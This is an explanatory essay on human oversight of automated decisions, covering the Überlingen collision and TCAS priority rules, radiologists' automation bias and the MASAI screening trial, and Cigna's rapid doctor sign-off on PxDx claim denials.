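The controller did not know that TCAS had issued any instructions. They sounded only in the cockpits, and nobody had yet activated the function that would send them to the ground automatically, so he depended on the pilots to tell him. The Tupolev's crew never mentioned their instruction. The Boeing's crew reported theirs after 23 seconds, as soon as the busy radio channel allowed. By then the controller was dealing with another aircraft on another frequency and did not hear them.

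Because his radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, the Boeing's descent became visible on it only eight seconds before the collision. When he told the Tupolev's crew about traffic at 36,000 feet, the Boeing was already about 400 feet below that. As far as he could tell, the Tupolev was descending away from an aircraft in level flight, and he considered the problem solved.

### The night shift in Zurich

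The controller should have separated the aircraft before TCAS needed to intervene. To keep them the required 1,000 feet apart, he would have had to order the descent a minute earlier than he did.

Two controllers were on duty that night, but one had gone to rest about 20 minutes before the collision. No official procedure allowed this, though managers had tolerated it for years. The remaining controller did the work of a planner, a radar controller and an approach controller, along with some of the duties of the supervisor and the technical system manager. His assistant was not qualified to control aircraft. He then had to guide a delayed Airbus into Friedrichshafen airport, which meant moving to the next desk to use a different radio frequency.

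Technicians were reorganising the centre's airspace sectors that night, and their work had disabled the visual conflict warning on the controller's screen. The warning normally appears two minutes before two aircraft come within 6.5 nautical miles of each other. Based on the recorded distances, it would have appeared about 50 seconds before his last chance to order a normal descent. An audible warning still worked and sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it. A memo had said that controllers would be working in "fallback mode", but not that they would lose the visual warning.

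The work also required the technicians to switch off the main telephone system, and the backup had a fault. The controller tried seven times to call Friedrichshafen. Controllers in Karlsruhe, who had no authority over the aircraft, received their own conflict warning more than two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich. They could have called the aircraft on the international emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they could not reach. The BFU accepted their decision not to call, because a call would have caused confusion and might not have reached either cockpit.

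More help was available in the control room. A system manager and a coordinator from the centre's management were there for the technical work, but nobody had told the controller what their jobs were. He assumed the system manager had gone home. According to the investigators, the system manager could have suggested an alternative to the broken telephone.

Zurich had also had a warning in May 2001, when the same controller, working alone, let two aircraft come too close. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, held a 30-minute debriefing with him and added a distance scale to the radar screens. On the night of the collision, the scale was unavailable and he was alone again. Skyguide later accepted criticism of its controller training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

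### Rules that supported both instructions

The controller's order for the Tupolev to descend was defensible under international rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, required controllers to separate aircraft without taking TCAS into account. They had to stop directing an aircraft once its pilot reported a resolution advisory, but he had received no such report.

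The Boeing's crew could also justify their descent. Their company manual required an immediate response to an advisory and ruled out manoeuvring against it. They were on the same frequency as the Tupolev and could have heard the controller order it down, but under their manual that was no reason to disobey the advisory.

The Tupolev crew's flight manual contradicted itself. It counted the controller's instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision and described TCAS as an additional instrument. One table listed the response to "climb, climb" under the heading "Recommendation to the crew", but another page prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an advisory. The crew's descent therefore had some support in the manual but broke one of its explicit rules.

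The wider guidance was no more consistent. ICAO's operating procedures preserved pilots' "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict, while a technical annex stated that pilots must avoid manoeuvring against an advisory. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control but also told pilots they must follow it. Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities had published a leaflet telling pilots to follow TCAS when it contradicted the controller. The leaflet had no legal force for either airline, because neither Russia nor Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was based, was a member.

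Under Russian right-of-way rules, a pilot who saw another aircraft on the left at the same altitude was to descend, and the Boeing was on the left. But German rules applied at Überlingen, and the BFU considered right of way to be of no practical importance because neither crew could judge the other's flight path visually in the dark.

The investigators named two immediate causes, the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the advisory. They also blamed the contradictory regulations and the management that had tolerated having only one controller working at night. This division of blame seems fair. The manual's prohibition makes the Tupolev crew's choice harder to defend than the choices of the others involved, but the crew had only a few seconds to make it. Their airline had no simulator with TCAS, and its pilots had never had to respond to a resolution advisory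 in flight.

### The earlier near-collision in Japan

Seventeen months earlier, the same conflict had nearly caused a much larger disaster. On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board were on crossing courses. According to Aviation Safety Network, a trainee controller mistakenly ordered the Boeing 747, rather than the DC-10, to descend. TCAS then instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The DC-10's crew complied, but the 747's crew kept descending and avoided a collision only with a last-moment manoeuvre that injured 100 people, according to *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001*.

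The 747's pilot trusted the controller because he believed that the order took account of all the traffic, including the DC-10 (EUROCONTROL, 2022). This is usually a sensible assumption, since a controller sees many more aircraft than a pilot does, but it fails when the controller has made the mistake that TCAS is meant to correct.

Japanese investigators published interim findings in June 2001 and recommended a study of how pilots react to collision warnings (The Japan Times, *JAL near-collision report released*, 2001). They submitted their final report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision at Überlingen. Dawn reported that it advised pilots to follow the anti-collision system even against a controller's orders.

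### Settling who has priority

The BFU argued that, because of how TCAS is designed, the crew must follow the advisory at once and then tell the controller. Checking with the controller first would use up the time left for the manoeuvre. The investigators accepted in principle that the pilot should have the final decision, but added that a pilot has no better basis for that decision than TCAS.

Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, now requires crews to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, to notify the controller immediately, and to return to their assigned level after the message "clear of conflict". Crews must also follow their company's procedures, which may differ, so the guidance leaves some doubt about which instruction takes priority.

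While the crew follows the advisory, the controller is not responsible for keeping the aircraft apart. Responsibility returns when the crew reports that it is resuming its clearance (the flight path the controller had approved) and the controller acknowledges the report. ICAO had adopted this part of the remedy before Überlingen. Under the wording then in force, responsibility lapsed as soon as an aircraft left its clearance to follow an advisory. Read literally, that wording meant the Zurich controller stopped being responsible for separating the two aircraft when the Boeing began to descend, a few seconds before he repeated his order to the Tupolev. He had no way of knowing this, which is why a rule that moves authority from one party to another needs a signal that reaches both.

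Engineers also made TCAS cope better with a crew that does not comply. The version on both aircraft could already reverse an advisory, for example by telling a descending crew to "climb, climb now". It reversed an advisory only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, at least nine seconds had passed since the first advisory, and at least four seconds remained. The designers wanted to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots lose trust in the system. At Überlingen both aircraft descended at similar rates and stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude, so TCAS did not reverse its advisories.

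A TCAS modification called CP 112 already existed on the night of the collision, but neither aircraft had it. When EUROCONTROL simulated the encounter with the modification, TCAS reversed the advisories, and the Boeing could have avoided the Tupolev by climbing. A later version of TCAS, 7.1, includes reversal logic for two aircraft that keep converging in this way. It still needs at least one crew to follow two opposite instructions in quick succession.

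### How often crews comply

A clear rule has not produced reliable compliance. Drozdowski and Michalski describe a radar study of nine million flight hours in *What's Going On Up There?*. The study covered 365 days in core European airspace, according to the slides of *TCAS pilot compliance assessment* (2020). The researchers analysed 1,176 resolution advisories that lasted more than eight seconds, long enough for a pilot to respond. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* defines an advisory as "followed" if the pilot reacted correctly and the aircraft reached the expected vertical speed.

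Crews followed 38% of the advisories and flew 34% in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, by the international pilots' and controllers' federations (IFALPA and IFATCA), highlights the 34% figure. In about another 24%, the manoeuvre was too weak. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, though crews were still flying almost a third incorrectly. Compliance with plain "climb" and "descend" instructions did not improve much when advisories lasted longer. FlightGlobal reports that it never exceeded 30% and that opposite reactions reached 22%.

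Pilots' own reports are much more favourable. *TCAS RA Survey* covers the five years ending in 2017 and estimates that crews did not follow about 11% of advisories. About 15% of the pilots who had experienced an advisory had been in an event where the crew did not follow it. *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a summary of a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL and IATA, states that crews did not follow 15% of advisories, probably confusing the share of pilots with the share of advisories. It also reports that crews responded in the opposite direction to 6% of advisories.

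Part of the gap comes from different definitions. A pilot who climbs too gently may remember having complied, while the radar study counts the response as too weak. An aircraft that is descending when its crew hears "climb" also needs time to change direction, so an early radar measurement may show it still descending. But strict scoring does not easily explain the difference between 34% and 6% for opposite responses. Some pilots may not have noticed or remembered what they did, and those embarrassed by it may have been less likely to answer the survey. The radar figure is more reliable on how aircraft moved, although the survey is better evidence of why crews chose not to comply.

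The most common reason, at 45%, was that the crew had seen the other aircraft. A rule ranking TCAS above the controller does not address this problem. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew could see the Boeing's lights in the dark but could not judge its altitude from them.

It is also unclear from these figures how much the priority rule achieved, because both studies cover periods after it took effect and neither the 38% nor the 11% has a matching figure from before 2002. According to FlightGlobal, EUROCONTROL acknowledged that the radar study was "not well placed" to show directly whether poor responses reduce safety. The rule did settle which order pilots should follow, which removed the Tupolev crew's best justification for descending, but many pilots still fail to follow advisories promptly and accurately. Some newer aircraft therefore give them more help with the manoeuvre. Airbus describes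 one function that uses the autopilot and flight director to help crews follow the advisory, and another that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace.

### When an AI system should have priority

Giving a machine priority over a person makes sense for TCAS because the situation is narrow. It begins at measurable limits of time and distance, allows few actions, and ends with a "clear of conflict" message. Within those limits, TCAS also assesses the conflict better than the people involved. It recalculates every second from both aircraft's altitudes, while the controller waits up to 12 seconds for a new radar picture and pilots flying at night may see only the other aircraft's lights. Investigators could test its advice against recorded encounters.

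Emergency braking in a car nearly meets the same conditions. Software that ranks job applicants does not, and neither does an AI agent that chooses which files to delete. Their tasks have no such limits, and the person may know something decisive that the system does not. Ordering a reviewer to defer to such a system would require automation bias. A good average record would not justify the order, because the system needs to be better than the person in the particular cases where the two disagree.

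Much AI work can stop while people work out who is right, unlike two aircraft on a collision course. Where a pause is safe, the organisation can let either the reviewer or an automatic safeguard halt the work, and name one person who may restart it. This settles the conflict without anyone having to decide in advance whether the human or the machine is the better judge. Unnecessary halts waste time, and the person who restarts the work still has to be able to tell whether it is sound.

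## Doctors reading alongside an AI: when the order of judgement and the division of work matter

A radiologist reading a breast X-ray has far more time than a pilot on a collision course, so a hospital can choose whether the doctor or the software judges an image first, and how many doctors look at it. Official guidance mostly specifies only that a doctor must be involved. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve an AI's output before anyone uses it, according to BMJ Future Health (2026).

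### Who looks first, and at what

In the simplest arrangement, the doctor sees the image and the AI's answer together. This is quick, but the answer can influence where the doctor looks. The hospital can instead have the doctor record a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, then decide whether to change it. That protects the first judgement but saves no reading time, because the doctor still reads every image in full.

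A third arrangement treats the AI as a separate reader. European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the AI also read each one and the two radiologists did not see its result. Any image the AI scored above a set threshold went to a consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had picked it out. Three readers did better than the usual two. One radiologist plus the AI performed about as well as two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. Because the radiologists read without seeing the AI's result, it can influence people only at the conference.

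Finally, the AI can decide which cases a doctor reads. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its results on the spot. In a trial with 900 people, it detected 87% of those who had the disease. Even a skilled specialist who reads only the referred cases cannot catch the roughly one in eight it missed. The Swedish MASAI trial tested a milder version, in which a doctor reads every image and the AI decides which ones a second doctor also reads.

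### When the AI's answer comes first

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

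| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most easily led towards a rating that was too high. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that they were also less confident in their own ratings.

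These figures compare readings with right and wrong AI suggestions, not readings with and without an AI, so the gap includes the help that radiologists got from right suggestions. A wrong rating is also not the same as a missed cancer. Sánchez adds that no patient depended on the answers and that real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. He concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but not how large the effect is in practice. It could be smaller, or larger because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

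The problem is older than current AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases. In a 2003 study of heart tracings, physicians who received occasional wrong advice did much worse than they had unaided.

An AI can also mislead readers by failing to mark something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases unaided. The study is small and deliberately included many AI errors. But unlike Dratsch's study, it compares readers' performance with and without AI, so it is better evidence that an AI can make a reader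 worse.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. This suggests that much of the harm comes from physicians hearing another answer while still unsure of their own.

Training may not be enough to stop wrong AI advice from misleading doctors. In another trial in the same review, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. Some received advice with serious errors added in three of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received the advice without the added errors. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

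### Making the doctor decide first

If seeing the AI's answer early causes the trouble, an obvious remedy is to delay it. Such a delay is a form of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting quick judgement at the moment of decision to make the person think. Medicine used checklists and diagnostic time-outs this way before researchers applied the idea to AI.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 people whom they recruited online. Each participant saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI sometimes gave wrong advice. One group had no AI. Two groups saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also saw how confident the AI was whenever it was uncertain. The other three groups had some kind of forcing:

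- They decided first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could update their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

People in the forcing groups followed wrong advice significantly less than people who saw the suggestion immediately, but they still followed it in some cases they would have got right alone. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, so an employer who chose software by user satisfaction would tend to choose a less protective design. Forcing helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking. The main comparison groups the forcing designs together against the simple ones, so it does not show how much deciding first helps by itself.

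The result did not carry over to physicians in a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), a commentary on the trial, reports that 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 18 (37.5%) said so.

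One group formed its own view before seeing the AI's answer. According to Neely, this did not improve performance, and in the last block that group got 52% right, against 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The two scores average just over 58%, which suggests that the overall low of 58% also comes from the last block. If so, the physicians were not simply obeying the AI, because an AI with 0% reliability is always wrong and anyone who answered correctly had rejected its answer.

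The 13-point difference is weak evidence that deciding first does harm. The trial had 48 physicians, so a few could account for much of the difference, and Neely gives no margin of error. In the last block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the sounds with the visual cues, so the task changed along with the AI. More than a third of the physicians were still in training, and the researchers call their evidence initial. But the trial is evidence against treating forcing as a dependable fix, since the group that decided first showed no advantage even before the last block.

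The two experiments may disagree for several reasons, and neither was designed to choose between them. The most convincing explanation is that the value of a first answer depends on how well the person can judge the case. Most adults can see that the rice on a plate has more carbohydrate than the chicken, so a disagreement with the AI is useful information. Heart sounds are hard to classify, so a physician who commits to an uncertain answer and then sees a different one may be no better able to tell which is right. This would explain why forcing did not help, but not why the forcing group did worse.

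The kind of failure differed too. Deciding first helps a person question individual pieces of advice, but the heart-sound physicians also needed to notice that the system as a whole was getting worse. Those who had recorded their own answers would have seen more and more disagreements, but unless told who was right, they could have blamed themselves.

Motivation is a less convincing explanation. On this account, physicians in a diagnostic study have less to gain from being slowed down because they are probably thinking already, while online workers may otherwise click through a task. But Buçinca and colleagues found the larger benefit among people most inclined to think hard, and physicians are probably closer to that group.

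If doctors decide before seeing the AI's answer and the hospital stores their first answers, it can later count how often the AI changed a doctor's mind and check whether the changes were for the better. This advantage does not depend on either result, and it is lost when doctors see the case and the AI's answer together.

### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

The strongest evidence in favour of a doctor working with an AI comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial that changed the division of work. It ran at four sites in south-west Sweden, within the national screening programme. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the method and the results for the first 80,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026)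 reports the final results.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women entered the trial. After each mammogram, the hospital's image system randomly assigned it to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Neither the woman nor the radiographer who took the images knew which group she was in, but the radiologists did because they could see the AI's output.

In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the beginning. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists first read the images without the marks and then looked again with them. The procedure thus used cognitive forcing only for the marks.

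The software separately flagged the highest-risk 1% of examinations, and radiologists were instructed to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. A radiologist always made the final decision, and could refer a doubtful case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

The first 80,000 women included 39,996 in the AI group, and their results show how sharply the scores sorted them:

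| AI risk score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The software failed to score the remaining 306 women, who had standard reading.

The trial was designed to measure interval cancers, which took longer. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some are new, but others were visible on the earlier images and missed. A screening method that saved work by overlooking cancers would eventually lead to more interval cancers.

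| Whole trial | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings, and screening found about 29% more cancers in that group. This increase was statistically significant in the whole trial, although it had narrowly missed significance among the first 80,000 women. False positives did not increase, with about 1.5% of healthy women in each group recalled unnecessarily (a specificity of 98.5%).

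The trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. Lund University's announcement of the results, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, reports 12% fewer in the AI group (82 against 93), but the uncertainty runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI-supported method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did. Fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89) or large (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as description.

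### Why this division of work succeeded

The saving came from skipping second readings that would rarely have found anything. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists read each standard examination about 2.1 times on average, counting consensus meetings, and each AI-supported one about 1.2 times. Radiologists did not have to read faster, and at least one still read every woman's examination.

The 490 examinations that the software flagged as highest risk made up 1.2% of the AI group but contained 56% of the cancers found in that group. Lång and colleagues say they meant to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected a high score to make radiologists more likely to recall a woman and a low score to make them less likely.

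Deliberately using automation bias helped here because the AI's information was good. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found 41 more cancers in the AI group, with only three more false alarms (617 against 614). If radiologists had merely become more suspicious, false alarms would have risen noticeably too, so the AI's scores and marks apparently gave them better evidence about which women had cancer.

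It also helped that radiologists could check the AI's marks quickly. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI support has worked better for images than for open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can look at the marked spot on a mammogram, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. He contrasts MASAI with a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a model now several generations old, scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. His explanation is plausible, but he calls it a hypothesis because the trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little from the model.

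Roles and authority were also clear. The AI decided how many radiologists read an image, and a radiologist decided whether to recall the woman. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, and 14 of the 16 had more than five. MASAI tested all these features together, so it cannot show which of them mattered. For example, every radiologist in the AI group first read the images without the AI's marks, so the trial cannot show whether that order made a difference.

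### What MASAI cannot show

The trial did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Overdiagnosis is a real concern given the final figures. With about 53,000 women in each group, the detection rates imply that screening found roughly 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance affects both numbers, but most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Finding some of them early may save lives, and others may have needed no treatment. Among the first 80,000 women, the AI group had 60 in situ cancers (which have not spread into surrounding tissue), compared with 38 in the standard group. Lång and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may never become dangerous.

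Reading the low-risk examinations is the kind of monitoring task that people do badly. Most of the radiologists in the trial read at least 5,000 examinations a year. At that rate, one who read only examinations with scores of 1 to 7 would find about one cancer a year. No second radiologist would be there to catch a lapse, and the low score would suggest that there was nothing to find. The eye-tracking study gives reason to worry about these cases. The interval-cancer result is reassuring for the programme as a whole, but it does not rule out that radiologists read the low-risk images less carefully. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead to over-reliance in later years.

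The comparison with the standard group could also have been stricter. The second radiologist could see the first's conclusion, as is normal in that region, so may have been influenced in the same way as someone reading after an AI. Two radiologists reading independently might have found more cancers, or caused more false alarms.

In MASAI, one hospital unit read all the images, using one make of mammography machine and one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening. The upgrade therefore improved the software only at picking out cancers that radiologists already found.

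Settings may not transfer between hospitals either. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography AI was run at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, without affecting care, its threshold needed recalibrating. In an arrangement like MASAI's, a badly set threshold would deprive women of a second reader without anyone noticing. Checking the threshold regularly takes more work than starting to use the software. Many Swedish regions have already started AI-supported screening, and Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, calls getting started "a rather low bar" because in principle it only means connecting the software to existing systems.

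### When the AI is no longer there

Radiologists in the MASAI trial read without the AI in about half their sessions, because they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. This probably protected their skills. In the standard group, they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, the same as the programme's usual rate, so there is no sign that working with the AI had made them worse at reading without it. Radiologists at a hospital that uses the software for every examination do not get this practice.

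The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI software can highlight possible growths on the screen. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Sánchez reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had introduced the software into routine use. The researchers compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

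Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4%). The uncertainty range for this fall of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The study was observational, however, so the season, a trend that had already begun, or a change in the patients could have caused the fall. Once a centre has the software, doctors still do some examinations without it. If the patients in those examinations were less likely to have adenomas, the detection rate would fall even if the doctors were as good as before. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for recorded differences, but they could not adjust for unrecorded ones. Even if the doctors did miss more adenomas, they may have been less attentive without the prompts rather than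 less skilled, and attention might recover faster than skill.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again, and counted those in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

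| | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group changed significantly from the first phase to the last. The design has an advantage over the Polish one because the same doctors worked through planned phases and did all their examinations without the software once it was removed. But the phases always came in the same order, and the less experienced doctors were gaining ordinary practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

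The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian estimate ranges from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish estimate, after adjustment, is a fall of 31%, with a range of 11% to 47%. A modest decline would fit both. The Norwegian study, by Pedersen and colleagues, also counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres. In one of the randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, the AI's benefit was concentrated in adenomas under a centimetre, many of them 5 millimetres or smaller. Doctors who had come to rely on AI prompts to find polyps under 5 millimetres could miss more of them without any change in the Norwegian figures.

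The difference may also be because the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the software, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. If so, deskilling would be a greater risk where the AI is most useful, because doctors there have the most reason to stop searching for themselves. Neither study tested this. A hospital can check whether its own doctors are losing skill by having them do some randomly chosen examinations without the AI and comparing the results over time.

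## Signing without deciding: insurance claims, credit scores and European law

In the MASAI trial, a radiologist examined every woman's images before deciding whether to recall her. Other organisations require a qualified person's signature but give that person almost no opportunity to decide anything.

### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, could reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. The journalists drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees, several of whom spoke anonymously.

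Cigna called the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The company had hired Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, in 2010 to find savings. He and his team listed the tests and treatments Cigna would accept for particular illnesses, and software compared the procedure on each claim with the diagnosis. If the two matched, Cigna could pay automatically. If they did not, the software marked the claim for denial, and a doctor signed a batch of denials electronically. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 cases took about ten seconds.

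The software sorted by rules rather than modern AI, looking things up in a list that people had written. Cigna goes further and says that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm", in a statement that Hilton (2025) quotes in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Looking up pairs of codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though a very simple one. The case is therefore evidence of how human approval can fail, not of how accurate AI is.

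Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, but paying a claim requires no such review. Traditionally, a nurse screened the claim and a medical director then reviewed it, which could cost a few hundred dollars. For cheap tests, the insurer Cigna had found it less expensive to pay claims than to review them.

PxDx changed that calculation. In 2014, Cigna considered adding to the list a test for nerve damage that it had previously paid for without review. It estimated that it would reject more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per rejected claim. A traditional review would have cost more than that, so from the beginning the savings depended on the doctor spending very little time on each claim.

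### Checking the 1.2 seconds

According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. At the average speed, this would have taken her about one 40-hour working week.

Spending one minute on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 5,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 16 doctors over the two months. Muney told the journalists that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors.

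The 1.2-second figure comes only from Cigna's internal documents, and ProPublica does not explain how Cigna measured the time. Patients who later sued the company repeated the figure, and so did the judge, but neither had checked it independently. The former doctor's account implies about 0.2 seconds per case. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which Cigna filed with the patients' lawyers, the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but does not give a different one. Even if the true average were 50 times higher, the doctors would have spent only a minute on each claim.

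### What the doctors could judge

Cigna argues that its doctors did not need long. The company says PxDx speeds up payment for routine services and sends only mismatched claims to its medical directors. The directors review the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information, and approve the denial if they agree. Cigna bases its policies on published medical research, so a doctor does not have to work out from scratch when a test is useful.

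This is a reasonable defence where the policy leaves no room for exceptions. If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, reading the patient's file will not change the decision. But Cigna rejected these claims as "not medically necessary", and whether a particular patient needed a test can depend on facts that the codes leave out. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims marked for denial lacked even the patient's race and gender.

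Nick van Terheyden's claim shows what the codes could miss. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency because he had persistent bone pain, and a blood test in 2021 confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previous deficiency, although the test was how his doctor had discovered the deficiency. An independent reviewer then read his medical record and, seven months after the test, found that it had been necessary. Cigna paid.

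The case shows that the first signature added no protection against an exception the list did not cover, and that catching such an exception required someone who had the record. One case is little evidence of how many of the other denials were wrong, and the list may have given the right result for most of them.

Cigna also points out that it reviews these claims after patients have been treated, and that most patients pay nothing extra when it denies a claim. The harm to an individual was therefore usually small, which helps to explain why few people were likely to object. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% would appeal.

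### The lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their plans promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plans. He added that, on the patients' account, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

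At this stage, a judge has to assume that the patients' allegations are true. Drozd therefore interpreted the promise but did not establish what Cigna's doctors did. He also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified terms in their plans that required Cigna to pay.

Three of the six original plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, whose name is on the lawsuit, could not pursue the claims about PxDx. Cigna submitted evidence that it had not used the system on their cases, and they had nothing to contradict it. They had sued over decisions without knowing how the company had made them. The patients say that Cigna routinely concealed its use of PxDx, while Cigna says that it sends a separate letter explaining each PxDx denial.

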